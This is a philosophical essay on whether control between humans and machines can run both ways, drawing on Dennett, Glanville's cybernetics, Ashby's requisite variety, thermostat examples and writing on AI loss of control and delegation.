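# Does control between humans and machines run only one way? Direction of control and unequal power

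## What it means to say that control runs one way

Engineers use "control" to mean bringing a quantity to a chosen value and holding it there despite disturbances. In this sense, a helmsman controls a ship's heading and a thermostat controls a room's temperature. People also use the word for what one person does to another and for what people do to machines. When they use it about people and machines, they nearly always mean that humans control machines. The fear that machines might come to control humans is old. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, finds the theme of technology out of control both in several centuries of writing and in today's calls for "humans in the loop" and for machines that remain instruments of human designs. One current version of these calls, "meaningful human control", requires that people be able to steer a system and answer for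 what it does.

Writers on artificial intelligence mostly treat control as running one way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent accounts of "loss of control" and finds that they frequently concern humans failing to constrain the AI system itself, and often leave control undefined.

The demand that humans keep control of machines contains three claims. The conceptual claim is that control by its nature runs one way, so that if A controls B in some respect, B cannot control A in that respect. The descriptive claim is that control currently runs from humans to machines. The normative claim is that it ought to. Critics of the demand often address only one of these. Two writers surveyed by Chin and colleagues, for example, do not address the conceptual claim. Lee (2021) denies the descriptive claim, holding that people never had control and so cannot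 lose it. Nyholm (2022) casts doubt on the normative claim by observing that self-control is usually a good thing and control over others usually is not.

The claims are also more independent of each other than they look. Even if the conceptual claim is true, it leaves open who does the controlling, and a machine that controlled a person would, by the same logic, be beyond that person's control in that respect. Humans might also control every machine, with no machine controlling any of them, even if the conceptual claim is false. And the normative claim has a point only if the descriptive one could be false, since nobody needs to demand what cannot be otherwise. So an argument that moves from the meaning of "control" to the conclusion that humans are rightly in charge skips at least two steps.

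### Four notions in one car journey

Who controls whom when a woman uses a navigation app to drive through a city she does not know? She types in an address, and the app computes a route. The app plays a recorded instruction to turn left at the church. She misses the turn, and the app computes a new route from where she is.

Influence is the easiest thing to find here, because the voice influences her simply by making a difference to what she does. Influence doesn't require a goal, so rain influences her driving too.

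Control needs a goal value and some correction towards it. When a parked van blocks a driver's lane, she steers round it and comes back. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, describes this as the ability to keep to a course and reach a goal in the face of impediments, and illustrates it with a contrast from William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in between, they just press against the card. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs it. The filings follow a fixed path, so where they end up depends on accidents, while Romeo varies his path to reach a fixed end. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) models perfect control mathematically as a constant function, one that sends every starting state of a system to the same desired state. Real control only approximates this, but the model explains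 why a single shove, however hard, is influence and not control, because where the object ends up still depends on where it began.

"Power over" is a relation between agents. A has power over B when A can get B to do things that B would not otherwise do, a standard formula that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957 and Lazar (2024) restates in *Automatic Authorities*. A can do this by affecting how well B's life goes, changing B's options, or influencing B's beliefs and desires. The company behind the navigation app has a little of this power, because it can route the woman down a street she would never have picked by shaping her beliefs about the traffic. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are) and its scope (how much of B's life they reach). Both are slight for one driver, but he adds that a tiny effect on very many people can amount to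 a great deal of power over them collectively.

He also treats "power over" as the same thing as control, but it seems better to separate them here. His own example of a bare exercise of power is Alice breaking Bob's arm. That is certainly power, but Alice need not be holding anything about Bob at a goal value, and she may have no further plans for him. Conversely, people control room temperatures and river levels, which have no will to bend.

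Being in control, finally, describes the woman's own situation and doesn't require a second party. She can decide where to go, change her mind on the way, and get there, so she may be in control even while obeying every instruction the voice gives. A skilled driver lost in fog without a map, by contrast, can handle the car perfectly but is not in control of getting home.

### Dennett's definition

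The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined the relational notion of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. On his account, A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. Control in this sense is an ability, so the owner of a parked car controls it even while it stands still. The ability only has to cover the car's normal states, so the owner doesn't need to be able to make it fly. The definition also requires the controller to have something like desires, which makes it hard to apply when the controller is a machine.

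The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that Dennett's treatment of free will did not go far enough for a programmer to use. McCarthy's *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, a 1988 draft, presents alongside it a notion of "can" from his earlier work with Patrick Hayes. In a system of simple automata connected by signal lines, the sentence "automaton 1 can put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10" is true if, with automaton 1's output lines disconnected, some sequence of signals fed into those lines from outside would bring automaton 3 into state 7 in time. The sentence is true even if automaton 1 will never send that sequence. This definition leaves out desires and adds a named state, a deadline and a starting configuration, none of which appears in the plain sentence "A controls B".

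Engineers have a definition of control similar to Dennett's "whichever". According to *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, a network is controllable through a few chosen variables if intervening on them can take it from any configuration to any other. If it cannot, one can measure the fraction of configurations that those interventions do reach, which makes control a matter of degree rather than all or nothing.

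A case from the philosopher John Martin Fischer, which Usher discusses, shows how reach differs from steadiness. A driver turns right at a crossroads, as she intends. Unknown to her, a fault in the steering would have stopped the wheels from turning left. On Dennett's definition she does not fully control the car's direction, because left is one of the car's normal states and she cannot put it there. Yet she plainly guides the car through the right turn, and would have guided it round a pothole on the way. *The contours of control* measures steadiness by a success rate, which is how often an agent who tries to carry out an intention would manage it across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. A learner can in principle put a car anywhere but does so unreliably, while a tram driver can reach only the places the rails lead to but reaches them nearly every time. Which of them has more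 control depends on whether one means reach or steadiness, and quite a few disputes over "full" control of machines seem to go wrong by confusing the two.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and that are not already certain to come about, and then to reach them reliably. They drop the idea of control *of* something because a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, and people care about whether they can eat. Under their definition, nobody is in control of travelling faster than light, which is impossible, winning a fair lottery, which no one can do reliably, or the sunrise, which would happen anyway.

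They call whatever sets the goals an entity (a person, a firm, a research community, perhaps an AI), and whatever the entity uses to reach those goals a system. The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of her own method of teaching. They avoid the terms "controller" and "control-ee", partly because that wording hides the setting of goals and partly because it presupposes an asymmetry that may not exist once one separates control from power and influence.

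An entity in control has to meet four requirements, and their running example of a delivery company shows what each involves.

- *Goal-setting.* The company must be able to set goals and to reset them. If a storm closes the road, insisting on the old delivery time is a failure of control, and sending the parcels by another route is an exercise of it.
- *A working loop.* Its system must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over, with each round of sensing picking up the effects of the last intervention.
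- *Enough variety of response.* The cybernetician Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a repertoire to match the disturbances it meets. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Spare vans that the company's own rules keep in the garage add to the first and do nothing for the second, and it is the second that counts.
- *Aligned subgoals.* The drivers have goals of their own, and these must fit the company's at the points where they meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work is irrelevant. Her wish to finish early by leaving parcels on the pavement is not.

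The last two conflict. Every rule that keeps drivers working toward the company's goals also removes some response a driver might have used when something unexpected happened, so a company can lose deliveries by controlling its drivers more tightly.

On this account, control depends on who has it and at what level. The company reliably gets its parcels delivered, but it cannot set and achieve the driver's goals from moment to moment, such as when to brake or how to carry a heavy box. Hiring a driver is routine for the company, but taking the job may be one of the larger decisions of the driver's life. An entity can also control a goal without controlling all of its subgoals. For example, the company may get a parcel across town even though it could not have done so by the road it first chose.

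Being in control is a property that the company and the driver can both have, without either taking it from the other. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges lose some control over reaching sound verdicts but no machine gains control of the court.

The definition from Chin and colleagues gives no measure of how wide a person's choice of goals has to be. Suppose a driver has come to want only what her app suggests. Her goals are attainable and she reaches all of them. Chin and colleagues would presumably not count her as fully in control, since they list a partly lost ability to set goals as one way of losing control, but they don't say how much choice she would need. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* distinguishes merely influencing someone's goals from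 being decisive over them, which means either making her aim at something else or *letting* her keep her aim. An app that suggests a route only influences the driver's goals, while an employer who can dismiss her for leaving the route is closer to being decisive over them. Philosophers study a closely related condition called domination, which is subjection to a power that nothing forces to answer to one's interests.

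### One-way, mutual and merely non-mutual

Relations differ in what they allow in reverse. If Ann is Ben's parent, Ben cannot be Ann's: "parent of" is a one-way relation. "Married to" has to hold in both directions. "Writes letters to" can hold in one direction or in both. Writing C(A,B) for "A controls B" in some fixed respect, the possibilities are these:

- Control is one-way if, for every A and B, C(A,B) implies that C(B,A) is false.
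- A and B control each other mutually if C(A,B) and C(B,A) are both true.
- A's control of B is merely non-mutual if C(A,B) is true and C(B,A) happens to be false, though nothing in the relation rules it out.

The conceptual claim is the universal one, that control can never be mutual in the same respect. A single case of such mutual control would refute it, but no number of cases where control happens not to be mutual could establish it, just as a thousand unanswered letters do not show that letters cannot be answered.

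If control runs only one way, then nothing controls itself, because putting the same name in both places makes C(A,A) imply that C(A,A) is false. Yet people speak of self-control without finding it paradoxical, and Dennett (2019) describes a thought experiment, devised with Keith Frankish, in which they move a human pilot's controls on board a drone step by step until no agent but the drone itself controls it. A defender of the one-way view can fairly reply that in such cases one part controls another part. This reply works by saying more exactly what controls what, and the same step will remove most of the conflict between people who say that control runs one way and people who say that it does not.

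McCarthy's notion of "can" offers a sharper test. Suppose an engineer connects two lamps so that, at every tick of a clock, each copies what the other showed at the previous tick. If the engineer disconnects lamp 1's output and sends outside signals to lamp 2 in its place, lamp 2 will turn on or off at the next tick according to the signal. In this sense, lamp 1 can put lamp 2 into either of its states, and the same test shows that lamp 2 can do the same to lamp 1. The ability to put another thing into any of its normal states therefore runs both ways here, over the same kind of variable and the same stretch of time.

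Dennett's definition does not strictly apply to lamps, because lamps want nothing. But two experienced dancers do have wants, and each may be able to steer the other anywhere on the floor by light pressure of the hand. They cannot both lead at once, however, and each can steer only if the other responds. This may explain much of the appeal of the one-way view. To describe A as controlling B, one treats B for the moment as the part that responds, and it is easy to mistake that feature of the description for a fact about A and B.

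### What "A controls B" leaves out

A claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies the variable, goal value, level and period. This is true even of a single bodily movement. *On Automaticity and Control* gives the example of someone reaching for a particular cup. The person controls which cup the hand goes to, but the sequence of joint rotations is automatic, so there is no good answer to whether the reach as a whole is controlled or automatic.

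The delivery driver, now with a navigation app in her van and a trade union behind her, gives a fuller illustration.

| Variable | Goal value | Level | Period | Who holds it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van's position on the road | Middle of the lane | Handling the van | Second by second | The driver |
| Route | Quickest way to the next address | One delivery | Minutes | The app and the driver together |
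| Order of addresses | The company's list | The working day | A day | The company |
| Length of a shift | Ten hours at most | Terms of work | Years | The drivers, through their union |

"The driver controls the van" and "the company controls where the van goes" can both be true because they describe control over different things. Similarly, a company and its drivers control each other if the company sets the order of addresses and the drivers set the length of a shift. Mutual control of this kind, in different respects, is ordinary. The period matters as much as what is being controlled. During one trip the driver may follow the app at every junction, while over a month she decides whether to use it at all.

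Some real conflicts remain after this analysis. If the driver wants the quickest route and the company behind the app wants to keep vans off a congested bridge, they are pursuing different goal values for the same variable, at the same level and over the same period. At most one of them can succeed. The true part of the conceptual claim is probably that two controllers with incompatible goals cannot both control the same variable, but this is much weaker than the full claim. It does not follow that whichever of them prevails is beyond the other's control in everything else, or that the same one will prevail tomorrow.

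Filling in the four blanks also has a drawback. The resulting list of who controls what gives the van's position in its lane and the order of addresses one line each, as though they counted equally. Distinguishing levels of control only partly corrects this. Whoever sets the list of addresses limits which routes are worth considering, while steering within the lane has no comparable effect on the list. But the driver can control more variables than the company does, for more hours of the day, and still have much less say over how her day goes.

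## Feedback and the argument that control is circular

A single case of two things controlling each other in the same respect would refute the claim that control by its nature runs one way. Ranulph Glanville, a British cybernetician who taught architecture, thought that any room with a thermostat supplies one. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and the thermostat is its stock example of a feedback loop, an arrangement in which the results of an action return as input to whatever acts next. The usual description makes the switch on the wall the controller and the boiler the thing it controls. Glanville's objection, in the form he gave it in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), goes like this:

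1. The switch turns the boiler on and off.
2. The boiler's heat, by warming the room, turns the switch on and off.
3. Whatever turns a thing on and off controls it.
4. So the switch controls the boiler and the boiler controls the switch.
5. Every system with feedback has this shape, so control in such systems is circular.
6. "Controller" and "controlled" are therefore "at best just roles", and control itself lies between the parts.

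Glanville's argument assumes that turning a thing on and off amounts to controlling it, though he never says so. He was more careful in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982), where he wrote that the heating "at least partially" controls the thermostat, since the boiler is only one of the things that warm a room. He had dropped this qualification by 2004.

Glanville also applied the argument to people. In *Chasing the Blame* (1995), he takes a dictator addressing a crowd as about the crudest case of one-way control, and points out that anyone who has stood in front of a crowd knows how it controls them too. He objects to treating the one-way description as the basic one, but does not deny that there are causes or controllers.

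In a survey article, *Second Order Cybernetics*, Glanville attributes the popularity of the one-way description to the physics of energy. The signal that returns to the switch carries almost no energy compared with the boiler's output, so early writers treated it as a detail and called the part that used less energy the controller. If one counts messages instead, the message from the room to the switch matters as much as the message from the switch to the boiler.

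The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics its name in a 1948 book. At the Macy conferences, held in the United States from 1946 to 1953, he and a group of biologists and social scientists, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead, discussed "circular causal" mechanisms. In 1968 Mead addressed the first symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics and asked the society to organise itself by the principles it studied. Heinz von Foerster, who had given her the topic, later distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems and so includes the observer. Glanville belongs to the second-order school. He compares first-order cybernetics to Newton's physics, which is still good enough for flights to the moon but is a special case of a more general theory.

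### A thermostat set to 20 °C

A numerical example makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a room loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the street. The street is at 5 °C and the dial is set to 20 °C. The switch closes when the room cools to 19.5 °C and opens when it warms to 20.5 °C, and the boiler supplies 6 kilowatts when it fires. Staying near 20 °C takes 3 kilowatts on average, so the boiler fires half the time. Suppose someone now interferes with this system in one way at a time.

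| Interference | Heat needed from the boiler | Share of time it fires | Room stays near | Dial reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 kW | 50% | 20 °C | 20 |
| Turning the dial to 22 | 3.4 kW | 57% | 22 °C | 22 |
| Opening a window, so that the room loses 0.3 kW per degree | 4.5 kW | 75% | 20 °C | 20 |
| Lighting a 2 kW stove | 1.0 kW | 17% | 20 °C | 20 |

Glanville is right that causation runs both ways. In every row, the room's heat flips the switch, and the stove keeps the switch open for longer than before. But turning the dial changes the room's temperature, while warming the room doesn't move the dial. The loop has only one goal value, and it is on the switch's side. The boiler's side has no equivalent, because there is no switch position that the heat brings about and restores when it is disturbed.

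A larger stove, at 4 kilowatts, supplies more heat than the room loses at 20 °C, so the boiler never fires and the room warms to 25 °C. The stove now completely determines the switch's position, but this is not control, because the stove does not hold anything at a goal value. If the street cools by three degrees, the room does too.

Glanville's own examples also show that a loop of causes is not enough for control, let alone mutual control. To show that causes can run in circles, *Chasing the Blame* describes rain clearing the sky, sunshine then warming the sea, and the sea evaporating into new cloud. We would not say that the sun and the clouds control each other, because neither keeps the other in any particular state.

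He is right about two things in the thermostat example. First, on Dennett's definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. If we ignore the wanting, heat controls the switch, because enough heat opens it and too little closes it. Second, the usual description is sloppy. The switch does not hold the boiler in any state, and it cannot keep the room at 20 °C by itself, because the boiler also needs gas. The sensor, switch and boiler together control the room's temperature, but it does not follow that the boiler controls the switch.

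### Testing for what a system controls

William Powers, who began applying engineering control theory to living things in the 1950s, devised a test for finding a system's goal value when there is no dial to read it from. The tester guesses which variable the system is controlling, then disturbs that variable slowly and gently enough not to overwhelm the system. If nothing is controlling the variable, it will shift about as much as the disturbance alone would move it. If it barely moves, and the system has changed its actions to cancel the disturbance, the guess is probably right, and the value at which the variable stays is the goal value. The tester usually needs several different disturbances to identify exactly which variable the system is controlling.

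The test gives the expected result for temperature in the heated room. Without the boiler's response, the open window would have cooled the room to about 15 °C, but the room stayed near 20 °C.

A defender of Glanville could argue that the heat controls another variable, the share of time for which the switch is closed. If someone holds the switch closed for ten extra minutes, the room overheats, the switch then stays open for longer than usual, and over the day the share returns to roughly a half. But the window raises the share to 75% and the stove lowers it to 17%, and nothing brings it back to a half while they last, because these changes in the share keep the temperature steady.

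The test can also show that a thermostat, strictly speaking, controls the temperature at its sensor rather than the temperature of the room, as it is usually described. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the boiler stops firing and the room goes cold, while the air at the sensor stays near 20 °C. The thermostat regulates the room only as long as the two temperatures match. Powers generalized this to people and animals, arguing that they act to control what they perceive.

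### Who moves the dial?

Glanville could answer that the loop leaves out the person who sets the dial. When a woman comes home, finds the room chilly and turns the dial to 22, she does so because of the room's temperature. The boiler's side of the loop therefore does affect the dial, through her.

This is a fair point, and it brings in a second controller. She turns the dial up again if the window stays open and a draught reaches her chair, and turns it down if the sun comes out. Powers's test now shows that she is controlling how warm she feels, partly by setting the dial. He thought that living things are built like this throughout, with higher loops setting the goal values of lower ones. So widening the loop leads from the goal value on the dial to hers, and the boiler still has no goal value of its own.

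Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes an arrangement in which a controller chooses the target, a regulator carries out that choice, and disturbances enter separately. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets the outcome it chose regardless of the disturbances. Ashby assumed throughout the book that outside considerations had already fixed the goal, and he left the question of who fixes it to others.

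Heating may also influence the woman's idea of comfort. Years in a warm house, for example, may have made 20 °C feel cold to her. But the heating would control her idea of comfort only if it pushed that idea towards a particular value and pushed it back when it strayed. A boiler does not do that, though a company that sells gas might try to. The dictator and the crowd differ from the thermostat for the same reason. The crowd may want something from him, such as lower taxes, and may cheer or jeer until it gets it. Both sides can therefore have goal values, which makes mutual control possible, but the thermostat example is not evidence for it.

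### Goals in the eye of the observer

Glanville replies more radically that the goal was never in the thermostat. He argues that an observer outside a system sees the system and a state it tends towards, and supplies the purpose that joins them. An observer who is part of the system cannot separate the two, so goals and purposes appear only in first-order descriptions. He claims only that we can never know whether there are goals, not that there are none. *Behaving Well* (2003) likewise places causes in the observer's account of what happens. It adds a principle of reciprocity: if something can hold of one side of a distinction, it could in principle hold of the other. On this view, someone who credits the switch with a goal could just as well credit the boiler with one.

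Observers could describe the system either way, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose an observer says that the boiler's goal is to keep the switch closed half the time. She should then expect the share to return to half after someone opens the window, but it rises to 75% and stays there. Observers choose which variable to watch, but they don't determine whether it stays stable when disturbed. *Behaving Well* itself acknowledges that "might" does not mean "will".

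The reply also weakens Glanville's own argument. If causes belong to the observer's account, so does the premise that heat turns the switch on and off, and the case for mutual control is only one way of describing the loop. He would probably accept this and say that the circular description is more general, as Einstein's physics is more general than Newton's. But a more general theory ought to explain at least as much as the one it replaces, so the circular account must include the dial to explain why the room stays at 20 °C rather than 25 °C. Glanville does include it. He refers to a "goal-temperature" in his survey, and in a later column, *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, he describes the thermostat as comparing the room's temperature with a desired one.

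His caution seems more justified where nobody can run the test. Opening a window and waiting an hour is easy, but deliberately disturbing a government or a market may be costly. Many things also change at once in these systems, and two observers can disagree about the goal indefinitely.

### How many responses a controller needs

Glanville also concluded from the circularity of control that two things that control each other must be equally complex. He based this on Ashby's law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states a thing can be in.

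Ashby explains the law as a game played on a table with an outcome in each cell. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, trying to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. The table Ashby uses to derive the law has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome occurs twice in the same column. To get the same outcome *k* in several rows, the regulator therefore has to use a different column for each. After three rows it has used all three columns, so the fourth row must give a different outcome. Since each outcome can cover at most three rows, nine disturbances met by three responses leave at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes, and twelve disturbances would leave at least four.

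In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. If one takes logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Only more variety in the responses can further reduce the variety of outcomes. A press photographer photographing twenty subjects, each needing its own exposure and focus, needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the pictures come out alike.

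If the condition on the columns is relaxed so that an outcome can occur *k* times in a column, several disturbances lead to the same result without any change of response, and the minimum falls to *r*/(*ck*). Thick walls have this effect for a room, since many kinds of weather make no difference inside. This partly explains why a boiler with only two states can keep the room warm all winter. It also helps that the boiler acts repeatedly, since one that can switch once a minute has 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of firing in an hour.

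Glanville states the law in a different version, on which a controller must have at least as many states as *the system it controls*. If A controls B, then A has at least as much variety as B. If B also controls A, then B has at least as much as A. So the two must be equal. The last step is sound arithmetic, but the inference takes several things for granted:

- It assumes that each side does control the other, which the thermostat failed to show.
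- It compares the controller with the thing controlled. Ashby's law compares the regulator's responses with the disturbances, which in a heated room are draughts and stoves and not states of the boiler.
- It needs control to be complete and the table to contain no helpful repetitions. A regulator that only has to keep the room between 19 °C and 21 °C can manage with less.
- It treats the two directions as one problem. A haulage firm may have three ways of dealing with three kinds of late delivery, while its drivers' union has twelve ways of dealing with twelve kinds of grievance. Each may control its own variable, and nothing makes three equal twelve.

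The thermostat is no test of the inference either, because the switch and the boiler have two states each and would match whether Glanville was right or wrong. In the later column, he also uses equal variety to distinguish control that only constrains a system from control that helps it reach a goal. He thinks that a controller with less variety than the system can only constrain it, and in an undesirable way, while equal variety allows the two to share control.

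Ashby's arrangement of controller and regulator is hard to reconcile with this. The woman at the thermostat may only choose between 20 and 22 degrees, while the weather takes thousands of forms. She doesn't need a response to each, because the sensor and boiler respond for her once she has set the target. A controller who sets goals can therefore have far less variety than the regulator that carries them out. Ashby applied his law of requisite variety to Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, and concluded that as a regulator he amounted to exactly one man-power. That may be true of what a dictator can regulate in person, but it leaves out everything that others regulate to meet his targets.

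People also dispute how much anyone can learn about the world from the law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook other ways of building a good controller. Ashby had already conceded the first point, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment because it concerns which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. Whether the table fits a given real case remains open, and Glanville does not show that it fits two things controlling each other.

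Ashby's game also counts against the claim that control is circular, because its regulator sees the disturbance itself before any harm is done. A mouse regulates this way when it bolts on noticing the cat, as does a heating system that uses an outdoor thermometer to fire the boiler before the room begins to cool. Neither needs feedback on its own results, so there can be control without a loop. Glanville limits his claim to systems with feedback, so these cases don't refute it, but the limited claim amounts to little more than that loops are circular.

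Ashby comes closer to Glanville on feedback itself. An ordinary thermostat detects an open window only through a drop in temperature, so the room must cool a little before the thermostat can respond. The better it holds the temperature, the less information it receives, so Ashby concluded that this kind of regulator can never be perfect. A feedback controller gets all its information from the thing it controls. This is probably the best interpretation of Glanville's remark that the system must control the controller, though it describes dependence on a source of information rather than control.

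### Two controllers of one room

So far only one side has had a goal value for the temperature. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tsvibt (2022) describes a room in which two machines each have one. Someone sets the furnace to 90 °F (about 32 °C) and also switches on an air conditioner in the window. The room still gets hot, but the more powerful the air conditioner, the harder the furnace has to work. tsvibt concludes that a thing can have almost no effect on an outcome and still exert considerable force on whatever determines it.

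Milder settings show the point at which one device overpowers the other. Suppose the street is at 20 °C and the room still leaks heat at 0.2 kilowatts per degree. A 6 kW heater is set to 24 °C and a cooler to 18 °C.

| Cooler's strength | Room settles at | Which machine holds its goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | 24 °C | The heater, firing 47% of the time instead of 13% |
| 6 kW | 20 °C, the same as the street | Neither |
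| 8 kW | 18 °C | The cooler |

Both machines have sensors and goal values, and both correct for error, so the concept of control doesn't identify either one as the controller. The direction of control depends on their relative strength, and a larger cooler can reverse it.

When the two machines are evenly matched, both run at full power and their effects cancel. The room's temperature then rises and falls with the temperature outside, so neither machine controls it. Each has lost control without the other gaining it, which fits tsvibt's general remark that control is not conserved.

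With the 2 kW cooler, Powers's test would identify the heater as controlling the temperature but could easily miss the cooler, because the room stays at 24 °C through every small disturbance, just as it would if the heater were alone. The only sign of the conflict is the heater's fuel bill, which is three and a half times what it would otherwise be.

Even when the heater clearly wins, it doesn't control the cooler. The cooler is still set to 18, and it runs constantly because the room never gets that cold. To control the cooler as well as the room, someone would have to change its setting, which takes no heating power. The owner of the 2 kW cooler could likewise beat the 6 kW heater by turning down the heater's dial.

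## Whether a machine can be the one that controls

The heater and the cooler each had a goal value, but people had chosen both values. Many would say that this settles who was in control of the room. Behind that verdict is an argument that few people write out in full:

1. To control something is to be able to get it into a state that one wants.
2. Machines want nothing.
3. So machines never control anything.

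If the argument works, no machine has ever controlled a human, and control between humans and machines can only run from the human side. This is narrower than the conceptual claim, because it allows two humans to control each other, but it is probably closer to what people mean when they insist that machines are just tools. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument works if both are true.

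### Control without wanting

Dennett's definition supports the first premise, since it refers to the states that the controller wants. But suppose a woman with diabetes sleeps with an automatic insulin pump. A sensor measures her blood sugar, and her doctor has set the pump's target at 6 millimoles per litre. When a late supper raises the level, the pump delivers more insulin, and when the level drops, it delivers less. The pump holds a variable at a goal value despite disturbances, while the woman and her doctor are both asleep. If control required wanting, either nothing would be controlling her blood sugar or two sleeping people would be.

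In Dennett's definition, the controller's wants determine which state counts as success. The pump's target also determines this, so a target seems to be enough in place of wants.

Philosophers objected to this kind of reply in the early years of cybernetics. Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had argued that purpose was a useful concept for science, and Richard Taylor disputed this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) examines the criticism made by Hans Jonas. He held that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose scientifically and that we know purpose is real from our own experience of it, so on his view the pump only looks purposeful.

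Jonas may be right about purpose, but the first premise also assumes that control requires purpose in his sense. Someone could insist that it does and say that the pump merely "regulates" her blood sugar. But then we could ask all the same questions about who regulates whom, including whether a machine could regulate a person against her will.

### Whether machines want nothing

The second premise seems to hold for thermostats and insulin pumps, but it is less certain for language agents, which are programs built around a language model that make plans and carry them out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines what each of the main theories of desire implies about these agents.

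According to dispositional theories, wanting coffee is being disposed to act in ways that get you coffee. According to interpretationist theories, a thing has wants if attributing wants to it makes good sense of what it does. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents have desires on every viable version of interpretationism and every viable dispositional theory based only on behaviour. Many versions of these theories imply that simpler systems have desires too. Some may even imply that a thermometer does, which is one reason to add further conditions. Representationalists, who may be the majority of philosophers of mind, think desires depend on what happens inside a system, so behaviour alone can't settle whether it has them.

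A hedonic theory, which ties desire to pleasure, can support the premise that artificial systems cannot have desires, but only if they also cannot be conscious. Both assumptions are controversial. According to a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, desires on the standard theory depend on motivational structures and can function without consciousness.

Someone might also object that a language model's output doesn't reliably reflect any stable state inside it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses this objection as it applies to belief and treats it as largely an empirical question, noting that such states would help a system solve many kinds of problem. If the question is largely empirical, nobody can establish the second premise just by reflecting on what a machine is.

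The argument from wants also seems to use "want" in two senses. If wanting a state means being organised to bring it about and restore it, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, even of the pump. If wanting means feeling drawn to something, the second premise may well be true, but the pump is then a counterexample to the first. It is hard to find one sense that makes both premises clearly true.

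### Someone else's goal

A more careful defender of the argument drops the appeal to wants and grants that the pump has a goal value, but points out that the doctor set it. She says a machine's goal always belongs to someone else, so the person who supplied the goal is the controller and the machine is that person's instrument.

Getting a goal from someone else doesn't rule out control. If it did, most people at work would control nothing. A delivery driver controls her van even though the company gives her the addresses, and a sergeant who is ordered to hold a bridge controls it if he succeeds.

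The rejoinder also fails to distinguish who supplied a goal from who can change it now. If the doctor dies, the pump keeps working towards 6, but she no longer controls anyone's blood sugar. The same distinction matters in Dennett and Frankish's imagined case of a drone that takes over its pilot's work. Dennett stresses that a remote pilot can control a drone only because the pilot keeps receiving information about the effects of each joystick push. Moving those feedback loops on board lets the drone steer itself, but someone else may still choose where it goes.

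Not every goal a machine pursues comes from a person. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, trained a neural network to play lunar lander, a game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags before time runs out. They gave it the goal of landing successfully as often as possible and did not tell it how. Human players often steady the ship above the middle and then descend, but the network tended to fly outside the flags and then slide the ship along the ground to the middle. If landing outside the flags first counts as a subgoal, no person chose it. The researchers still chose the overall goal, so the rejoinder is wrong only about some of the subgoals.

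### How control passes along a chain

Saying that the doctor controls the woman's blood sugar *through* the pump describes a chain of control. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who posts as tsvibt, offers a vocabulary for such chains, though he says he cannot define control and relies on everyday notions such as "makes" and "selects".

He says that X transmits control to Z when X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. A general does this by giving orders to a commander who gives orders to privates. But affecting Y is not always enough. A programmer who makes code run faster without changing its results has little control over what it does for its users, although they may find new uses for faster code. Likewise, an engineer who makes the insulin pump quieter does not control anyone's blood sugar, but a doctor who changes the target does.

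Someone who controls a thing through a delegate can steer the delegate or give it a criterion. A person who turns a boiler on and off by hand is steering it and has to keep watching the room, whereas setting a thermostat gives it a criterion. tsvibt calls giving a delegate a criterion "criterial delegation", or "goal delegation" when the criterion is an outcome to aim at. It only works with a delegate that has criteria to apply, so nobody can delegate to a hammer in this sense. In his example, designing a car is mostly not delegation, because the car won't control anything. But when the designer decides how thick the axle should be, she also gives the lathe in the factory a target.

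He defines cybernetic control as criterial delegation by someone who is "mostly" superior to the delegate. Roughly, the superior party controls more kinds of thing, through longer chains, with more creativity and more readiness to look for new means. The delegator is only "mostly" superior because there would be no point in delegating to something worse at everything. The delegate usually exerts more force within some narrow range, as a boiler heats a room better than its owner could. Superiority makes delegation easier and more effective. Since the delegate understands less, it often needs new information and instructions from the delegator.

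### When the delegator is no longer superior

It is normal to delegate a task to a machine that is better at it. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people flew a lunar lander with two joysticks, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI copilot, without knowing which. They landed in the right place 14% of the time alone and 68.2% with the copilot. But someone who usually misses the landing site alone can still know what the landing is for and decide whether to keep the copilot.

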